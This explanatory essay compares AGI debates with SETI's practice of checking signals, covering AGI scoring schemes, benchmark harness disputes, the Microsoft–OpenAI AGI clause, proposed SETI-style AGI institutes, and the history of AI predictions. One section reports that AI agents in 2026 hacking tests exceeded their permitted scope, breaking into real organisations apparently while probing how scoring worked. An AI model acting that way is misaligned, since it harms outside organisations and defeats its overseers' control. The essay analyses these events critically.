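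Disputes over AGI also differ in kind from disputes over SETI signals. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, critics mostly accepted the team's account of what the model could do but disputed whether those abilities counted as general intelligence. Astronomers disagreed about where BLC1 came from, but they would all have known what it meant if it had come from Proxima Centauri.

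One response is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, at "emerging". A scale suits a technology that develops gradually, and it lets people report progress without declaring that AGI has arrived. Someone still has to decide which tasks to include.

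*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The tasks cover ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI under this definition. The paper grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

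| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
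| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts quickly without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but the profile is very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that engineers can hide such a gap, for example by feeding a model a huge amount of text at once, so that it seems to remember a project when it is rereading the notes each time.

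Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would earn 9 points from the two, as though speed could make up for being unable to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because the total can mislead. Scoring each model by its weakest ability would have given both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, so the same grades can show either rapid progress or none, depending on how they are combined.

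Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can do the grading. This makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for the exact questions, but two graders may reach different totals. The examples are specific to English, and the method leaves out physical skills and economic value, which other people consider essential.

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so a machine gets no credit just for what it already knows. According to Aguilera Briones, the three approaches "are three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one.

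Aguilera Briones tested a bold claim against six positions in the debate: that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held up only if good performance on many tasks is enough. It failed under definitions based on a scale of capability, on human psychological tests or on learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects the question. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and he used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer systems. But the exercise shows how the same evidence can qualify a system as AGI under one definition and not under another.

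Better tests may not end the argument, because people use "intelligence" to praise as well as to describe. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts, which include art and democracy, "essentially contested". Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply them even when they agree on the facts.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of agreement and encourages bad science. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead. This would help with verification, since other people can check a claim such as "this system can diagnose these diseases as accurately as a specialist." But companies have written AGI into contracts and raised money on the promise of it, so someone may still have to decide whether it has arrived.

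### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. In this test, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs, an AI system has to work out how to play unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a test of abstract reasoning that combines novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

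To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, keeps track of earlier moves and passes on its next one. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

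OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that its score has almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize treated 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing models and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, disputed that Astra was AGI.

These positions are compatible. ARC Prize ran both tests, so both scores are real. The 99.9 per cent is a fair measure of what the model can do with OpenAI's own tools, much as it is fair to judge an accountant who uses a spreadsheet. The 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models from different companies. Because the scores differ by 37 points, anyone who quotes either one should name the harness. Astronomers studying BLC1 also had to consider whether their equipment had helped to create what they saw.

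Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle whether Astra is AGI. Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues count the ARC-AGI tests under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 already had 7 of those 10. If Astra were otherwise no better than GPT-5, its total would be at most 60, compared with GPT-5's 57. Astra may well be better in other areas too, but evaluators would have to test those separately.

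A company can also train a model towards a test, a problem SETI doesn't face with signals from stars. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test. The best defence is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize does this with the games it uses for official scores, although a company's model sees them when it takes the test. Evaluators can also reword questions or write new ones of the same kind to see whether the score falls.

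Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still produce thousands of practice games in the same style. Training on them has the same effect as the search that turned up BLC1, but a much stronger one, because engineers keep whatever changes raise the score. Some of those changes will improve general reasoning, while others will help only with that kind of game. An evaluator cannot tell which are which from the score alone, and would need a quite different test of the same ability that the company did not know was coming.

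### Who decides?

SETI researchers also have a stake in their results, since finding a signal would make them famous. An AI company's stake is larger and more direct because the company builds the system, sells it and raises money based on what people believe about it. Aguilera Briones compares a company's own definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it. The standard may be technically sound, but outsiders have good reason to doubt it.

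For a time, Microsoft and OpenAI's contracts specified who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the earlier agreements, OpenAI's board could make that decision, and Microsoft would have no rights to the technology beyond that point. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

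A panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. OpenAI would gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft would lose, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. But the announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would use. The panel would have had to choose one, and Aguilera Briones's evidence suggests that choice could have decided the outcome.

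The arrangement appears to have lasted only about six months. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. That seems to leave the panel little or nothing to decide.

They had reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. That test would have been much easier to apply, since accountants could more or less check it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit is no sign of general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without having any. People can invent a clear boundary for AGI, but it may measure something other than intelligence.

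### Can anyone repeat the observation?

Most of the checks that ruled out BLC1 have a counterpart for AI.

| Check on BLC1 | Equivalent for a test score | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the telescope worked | Inspect the harness and the record of each run | Evaluators may not get full records |
| Point the telescope away from the star | Change the questions but not the ability they need | Someone has to keep writing new questions |
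| Search old data for similar signals | Search the training data for similar questions | Companies rarely publish their training data |
| Search other frequencies | Test the same ability in a different way | Experts disagree about what each test measures |
| Observe the star again | Repeat the test, ideally with other evaluators | The company may control access to the model |

ARC Prize already does part of this. It records every run along with the model's written reasoning, and its analysts have used the records from public games to work out where two earlier models went wrong. This is much closer to Sheikh and colleagues' analysis of BLC1 than to reporting a score.

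An AI model is easier to retest than a SETI signal. Evaluators can give a model the same test a thousand times and change one condition at a time to see its effect. Astronomers could not do this with BLC1. Any observatory with the right equipment can point at the same star, but that helps only if the signal is still there, and BLC1 did not come back. Neither did the "Wow!" signal, a burst that an Ohio telescope recorded once in 1977.

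Astronomers don't need permission to observe Proxima Centauri, but an AI company can refuse outsiders access to its model, limit what they may test or replace the model before they have finished. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on exactly the same system. For private models, the nearest substitute is a contract that gives outside evaluators access to a fixed version and lets them publish what they find, even if it reflects badly on the company.

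## Is SETI a model for preparing for an event that may never come?

Begoli and Sadovnik want AI researchers to copy the way astronomers check a signal. In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios* (December 2023), Daniel Castro had already proposed that governments copy the way astronomers prepare for one. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, he called for a "Search for Artificial General Intelligence" (SAGI) Institute as an alternative to new controls on AI.

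### A search instead of controls

Castro built on an argument that his colleague Hodan Omaar had made six months earlier. At the time, several AI researchers and company leaders had just signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, Omaar (2023) applied their reasoning to aliens. Many astronomers think intelligent aliens might exist, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced ones might come to conquer us. Yet no government restricts spacecraft in case they attract a hostile species, and none gives defence against aliens the same priority as preparing for pandemics. Omaar concluded that governments should not slow AI down for equally speculative reasons.

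Castro called both risks "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic", and worried that frightened politicians would hold back useful AI. Some people had proposed a panel like the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research. He doubted it could give clear advice, because AGI research is much less mature than climate science and experts agree on little. Others wanted a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he thought would treat AI like a nuclear weapon and probably lead to heavy restrictions. His main objection was that both bodies would manage AGI safety before anyone knew whether AGI was possible.

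The SAGI Institute would instead try to build agreement on the signs of AGI, tests for it, and what researchers should do if they found it. Companies and universities could volunteer their results, and whistleblowers could report researchers who hid theirs. Castro also hoped it would give the United States and China something to cooperate on. Two days after his article, Omaar presented the same idea to senators in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). She said the institute would only look for AGI and raise the alarm. Another proposed body, the "AI Safety Project", would have had its own computing power and access to companies' models.

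Neither Castro nor Omaar says who would pay. The SETI Institute, their model, started in 1984 with money from NASA and private donors, but Congress cancelled NASA's own search in 1993. Castro cites the response to possible aliens as sensible policy but doesn't mention the cancellation. Politicians have stayed calm about aliens partly because they found the subject funny, which would be a poor basis for AI policy.

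Begoli and Sadovnik draw a more precautionary lesson from the same comparison. They complain that nobody studies AGI rigorously enough, whereas Castro mainly wants to stop governments from acting too soon.

### Rules for a discovery nobody has made

SETI researchers have already written the kind of post-detection protocol that Castro wants for AGI, a set of rules agreed in advance for checking, announcing and responding to a discovery. The earliest, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), accepts that "the probability of detection may be low" but sets out rules anyway. That was reasonable, since a few pages of rules take little effort to write and astronomers would have little time to write them after a discovery.

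The International Academy of Astronautics' SETI committee shortened the academy's declaration of principles in 2010, mainly with radio signals in mind. The current version is the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026).

| Subject | 1989 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Find out whether alien intelligence is the most plausible explanation, then tell the other parties to the declaration so that they can observe independently | Confirm the evidence, ideally with several observatories, organisations and methods |
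| Before confirmation | No public announcement | No duty to reveal the checks, but scientists may need to answer rumours |
| False alarms | Discoverers may report the evidence as an unknown phenomenon | Promptly say so if a publicly reported candidate turns out not to be alien |
| After confirmation | Tell astronomers worldwide, the UN Secretary-General and the public | The same, with a peer-reviewed report that includes the data |
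| Records | Store the data permanently | Store the data in at least two places far apart, and share the analysis code |
| Replying | No reply before international consultations | No reply before consultations through the UN and other representative bodies |

Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* (2026) reports that the rule on false alarms is new and that the 2010 version required disclosure only of confirmed detections. The BLC1 team had published its negative result without such a rule. The 2026 version also asks institutions to protect their researchers, who might face harassment after announcing a discovery.

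Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, describe how they revised the protocols. They began in 2022 and sent a draft to the SETI committee in April 2025. About 15 per cent of the members commented, and the group used ChatGPT to help organise the comments. In August they sent a new draft to more than 350 people, including young researchers and space lawyers, and 30 replied. Most of those who rated the draft liked it. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the update had "involved more than 350 SETI researchers", a figure that seems to count everyone who was sent the August draft.

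The rule on replying took longest to settle. A 2024 draft made it stricter than the 2010 version, and the August 2025 draft offered softer wording. That autumn in Sydney, the group presented a version that said plainly that nobody should reply until the consultations had finished, and the final declaration kept that sentence. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report in *A new version of the SETI protocols* that the committee approved the declaration in a vote that ended in January 2026, and that the academy's trustees then adopted it.

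No version of the protocols has ever been binding. Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection*, points out that they have no legal standing to forbid anything. Garrett and colleagues chose not to ask institutions to sign the new declaration, because they wanted everyone in the field to share responsibility for it.

Castro's institute could draft similar rules for AGI fairly cheaply, and they might be useful. But SETI's rules apply as soon as astronomers find a possible signal, and astronomers broadly agree on what would count as one. Researchers who cannot agree on what AGI is would not know when to apply the AGI rules.

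### Is the danger still hypothetical?

Castro's argument depends on his 2023 claim that no existing AI system poses the danger people fear. It also depends on the assumption that waiting does little harm, which he implies but never argues for. Both assumptions look weaker after the events of 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents went well beyond what the test allowed and broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules and strengthened its monitoring, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Also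 in July, its rival Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both developers then paused some of their training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. A company that stops training loses time to its rivals, so these pauses are better evidence of real concern than a public statement. They do not show that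 the companies thought they were close to AGI, since a serious security hole would be reason enough to stop.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) says that some long-debated scenarios, such as AI systems that hack on their own or act in ways their developers cannot control, had begun to look "considerably less hypothetical" by the summer of 2026. The federation was promoting an AI safety fellowship, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the record supports its claim about these two scenarios.

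Castro could reasonably reply that the break-ins were security failures with ordinary remedies: isolating the tests properly, limiting what agents can reach, keeping records of what they do, and making developers pay for the damage. These remedies don't depend on whether AGI is near. Computer viruses have spread through companies for decades without being able to do any other intellectual task. Castro also said that his institute would not replace the normal regulation of products, so he could support all these measures and still call AGI hypothetical.

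The reply is right about AGI, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, though it acknowledges that the industry consensus disagrees. But the reply gives up much of the comparison with aliens, because aliens have caused no security breaches that would require governments to adopt ordinary security rules.

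It also exposes a weakness in the SAGI Institute. An institute that raises the alarm only when someone builds AGI would probably have had nothing to announce in July 2026. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for having policies ready for the aftermath of a serious AI accident, when the public will demand action and politicians may adopt whatever sounds good. An accident is a more practical trigger than AGI because people can recognise one without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

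Calling a risk "unprovable" doesn't settle how large it is. An article on Lawfare argues that experts estimate the risk of extinction from AI as they would any uncertain risk, by looking at earlier events. They can divide the scenario into steps, such as building a very capable AI and failing to align it with human goals, and look for past evidence about each. The 2026 incidents, in which developers failed to keep agents within set limits, are evidence about one of these steps but provide much less evidence about the others. Multiplying guesses for all the steps has the same problem as using the Drake equation.

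### What waiting costs

Governments lose little by waiting to prepare for aliens, because a hostile civilisation would exist whether or not they prepared, and they could do little about it. AI companies, by contrast, are working to produce the thing that people worry about, and they make progress while governments wait. Their customers also come to depend on the products. Axios describes users who want agents to have access to their email and the internet, although AI companies say that each extra permission can increase the risk of unintended actions. Once users depend on that access, withdrawing it would be harder than withholding it now.

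Acting early has drawbacks too. Castro feared that governments would stall innovations that could improve people's lives, and rules written for the chatbots of 2023 might have done little about the agents of 2026. Omaar cites the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thinks it would have been wrong to halt the research. The example shows that a frightening prediction can be false, but she chose it knowing how it had turned out. She still concluded that governments should look into the risks of AGI.

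Castro does not discuss the part of SETI's protocols that offers a better guide here. Astronomers may listen for signals without asking anyone, since listening cannot provoke a hostile civilisation. A reply might, and nobody could call it back, so under the protocols they should wait for international consultations before sending one. Building AGI is much more like replying than listening. If governments copied the whole of SETI's approach, they would want developers to consult widely before releasing an AGI, a step missing from Castro's proposal. SETI is therefore a poor argument for leaving developers alone, though it doesn't prove that consultation would work for AI.

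### Who gains by breaking a voluntary rule?

A scientist who ignores SETI's rules has little to gain. In 1989 The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* warned that people might make premature claims for "short-lived media attention". That attention would fade once other astronomers checked the claim, and the discoverer would look foolish. Following the rules mostly means doing what careful scientists would do anyway.

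People still break the SETI protocols, often without meaning to. News of BLC1 reached The Guardian before the team had published its analysis. Michael Garrett, who led the 2026 revision, told Cooper that the discoverer will probably be someone studying something else, who may never have read the protocols. New Space Economy, a trade blog, points out that governments and private companies could also ignore them. The rule against replying is the most fragile, because one person with a powerful transmitter could break it.

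AI companies also rely on voluntary rules, but they have far more to gain by breaking them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it.

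A company that cuts corners on its controls could release a model sooner, win customers and raise money more easily. It would also be harder to catch than an astronomer who reports a false signal, since most of the evidence would be inside the company. Firms that never signed the accord can ignore it, and each one that does gives the signatories more to lose by holding back.

Anthropic had already shown this pressure at work in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Changing the rule openly was more honest than breaking it in secret, but a promise that the company can rewrite gives the public little protection.

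Breaches of the accord should be easier to detect than breaches of SETI's declaration. An outside auditor, if truly independent, could notice a breach that the public would never see, and six companies are easier to watch than every astronomer in the world. The companies may also keep their word because they fear lawsuits or stricter laws. Developers will sometimes give up time voluntarily, as they did in the pauses of 2026, but those pauses came after incidents that had already embarrassed them.

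### Fears about our own society

Castro and Omaar suspect that we can learn more about people than about machines from the fear of AI. The history of SETI gives some support to this view. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, where scientists spent an afternoon discussing how artificial intelligence might revolutionise or destroy the world. Six years earlier, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had warned that a civilisation might die in a crisis caused by artificial beings it had created.

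Nuclear war worried them more. At the same conference, the American astronomer James Elliot suggested that the two superpowers detonate their combined nuclear arsenals in a single explosion far from Earth. Distant civilisations might detect the X-rays, and the superpowers would have disarmed. Philip Morrison, who had helped to start SETI with his 1959 paper, had also worked on the atomic bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Frank Drake included the lifetime of a civilisation in his equation less than a year before the Cuban missile crisis.

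Charbonneau argues that these scientists projected their anxieties about their own civilisation onto aliens, about whom they knew nothing. The projections have changed with the times. Some astronomers now propose looking for industrial pollution in the atmospheres of other planets, and many expect any aliens they find to be machines. Scientists also projected their hopes, as when Drake expected aliens to send us libraries of useful knowledge that would bring about another Renaissance.

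People do the same with AI, using aliens. Charbonneau notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants AI development shut down, compared building superhuman AI to meeting an advanced alien civilisation. Castro used aliens to argue for the opposite policy. Since nobody has met aliens, each man could give them whatever character suited his argument.

A fear can be a projection and still be about something real. The scientists of 1971 had no evidence that aliens blew themselves up, but the United States and the Soviet Union did have thousands of nuclear warheads. Charbonneau makes a similar point about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century. They feared that employers would use the machines to take away their living, though people remember them as enemies of technology.

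## What did AI researchers promise before, and what followed?

AI researchers have made predictions with dates since the 1950s, so AI, unlike SETI, has many deadlines that have already passed. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. One of the participants, Herbert Simon, made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and his colleague Allen Newell, who had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the predictions.

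| Prediction for 1967 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had posed in the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Critics never agreed on a test |
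| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | Psychologists took up computer models, but most of their theories did not take this form |

The chess prediction was the only one of the four whose outcome nobody could dispute, and the computer won thirty years later than predicted. Whether the others came true depends on what counts as an important theorem or as considerable aesthetic value.

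Simon's most quoted promise was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 in his study for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). The later date is probably common because Simon reprinted the essay containing it in a 1965 book. His deadline was therefore 1980, but machines still could not do all human work by 1985.

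Muehlhauser thinks people have exaggerated this promise. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep their greatest economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he was not describing a world without human workers. But that advantage concerns cost, and Simon still claimed that machines would be technically able to do all the work, which they were not. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes another of Simon's 1960 forecasts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), and this one is harder to excuse. Simon wrote that it would be possible in "much less than 25 years" to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations".

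In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network simulated on an IBM 704 computer. After about fifty tries, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported on 8 July that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Most of these abilities had no date, but a first machine able to read and write was supposed to be ready in about a year, for $100,000. Rosenblatt's team did build a machine that learned to recognise simple shapes and letters, but it could not read in any ordinary sense.

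In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate between languages. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the government had spent more than $400 million, had missed many of its goals and was offering the software free to anyone. The engineers had built working computers that ran many steps of reasoning in parallel, but Japanese manufacturers had little use for them.

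### Why the methods stalled

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), he singled out the "combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments. This term refers to the way the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of things being combined.

In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that considers every sequence of moves must examine about 35ⁿ positions to look n turns ahead.

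| Turns ahead | Positions | Time at 1,000 positions a second | Time at 1 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 21 days | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years | 26 days |

A chess computer that is a thousand times as fast can look only about two turns further ahead in the same time. Programmers found ways to skip lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, which at best doubles the search depth. Deep Blue combined this with special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Most everyday problems have far more options at each step than the 35 or so in chess, and no rulebook lists them. In the 1970s, AI researchers found that many of their key problems were "NP-complete (or worse)", according to a passage that Haigh quotes. No known method for solving such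 problems avoids explosive growth in computing time in the hardest cases.

Programmers could reduce the search by giving a program human knowledge about where to look. Lighthill found that programs worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. A chess program, for example, chose its moves using a formula that people had written for scoring positions. The need for such knowledge undermined the hope of a method that would work on any problem.

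It was also hard to get the knowledge out of people. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quotes two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, on pattern recognition. A person often classifies what he sees on a basis "unknown even to himself", so a programmer cannot copy the rule because the expert cannot state it.

By the 1980s, companies were paying for expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from specialists. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. But engineers had to keep changing the rules as the company changed its products. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that the system, by then called XCON, had more than 6,200 rules and that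 about half were expected to change every year. A company could afford that upkeep for a narrow problem with a lot of money at stake, but nobody could afford it for rules covering all of common sense.

Learning from examples would have avoided the need to write rules, but the early networks were too simple. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it should switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is present. It must stay off with no input, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it too, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are present.

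Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in 1969, and funding for neural networks soon almost disappeared. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but researchers had no widely used way to train them until the 1980s, and useful ones needed far more examples and computing power than the early laboratories had. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung phone from 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as the type of computer Rosenblatt used. In 1961, Minsky doubted that such a computer could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas with only more memory, but he thought it possible. Lighthill noted that machines could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits.

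### Did broken promises cause the AI winters?

An AI winter is a period when funding for and interest in AI fall because the field has disappointed expectations. Accounts usually begin in 1966, when a committee called ALPAC told the US government that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". American funding for machine translation then largely stopped. In 1973 the Science Research Council published Lighthill's report, and Britain ended its support for AI at all but two universities. The market for expert systems collapsed around 1987.

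Haigh accepts that an AI winter began in the late 1980s but denies that there was one in the 1970s. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The whole society grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

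Joining a group takes little commitment, and membership can grow while the field's leading laboratories lose funding. Haigh accepts that this may have happened. He thinks researchers at the few famous sites felt the cuts most and also wrote most of the memoirs, so their experience became the history of the whole field. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, goes further. He calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says overall funding from government and industry held up. The evidence for a general winter in the 1970s is therefore weak, although machine translation and British AI did suffer.

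The US government also had reasons to cut AI funding that had little to do with AI's record. ARPA, a Pentagon research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose, because the Vietnam War had made people worry about the military's power over universities. Under that rule, a laboratory could lose funding even if it had kept its promises.

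The Lighthill report looks like a clearer case of punishment for broken promises. Lighthill wrote that people had entered the field in 1950 or 1960 with high hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972". Respected scientists still wrote to him that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s. He replied that it was wise to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

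He saw some respectable progress in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought the work meant to join them, which he called "Building Robots", had failed. That work was the part of AI closest to the goal of general intelligence.

The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* (2020) and found that the council had steered this apparently independent review from the start. Haigh says more bluntly that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. Lighthill was an outsider who spent 39 days on the review and was paid £12.60 a day. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* notes that Lighthill listed many researchers but cited no specific papers. McCarthy ran Stanford's AI laboratory, so he had an interest in the matter too.

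Lighthill might have reached the same verdict without the steer. Agar argues that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council published his report with comments from other scientists. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with it, while Michie did not. The broken promises gave the council a good argument, but it was already looking for one. Similarly, the senators who cancelled NASA's search for aliens did not wait for its results.

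British AI funding had been cut over researchers' doubtful promises. It returned in the early 1980s, partly because Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose promises were equally doubtful, made other governments afraid of falling behind.

Broken promises explain the winter of the late 1980s better. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a government-funded bubble, centred on expert systems, that burst and began a two-decade slump. Companies' existing systems kept working, but firms had expected many more like R1, and narrow problems with large savings proved less common than the salesmen had suggested. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs also collapsed, because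 ordinary workstations had become fast enough and cost much less.

The promises about expert systems were mostly about profit and use. Muehlhauser's collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three had little to do with expert systems. Customers and investors were disappointed in a product, and their disappointment hurt the wider field.

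The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior AI scientists warned, while business was still booming, that expectations might be too high. The moderator, Drew McDermott, wanted his colleagues to prevent a winter by disciplining themselves and educating the public, but the warning, though correct, made little difference.

### How many researchers shared the optimism?

Simon was famous, but not everyone in the field shared his views. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when machines would match people. Sceptics may have had less reason to publish a date, so the surviving predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

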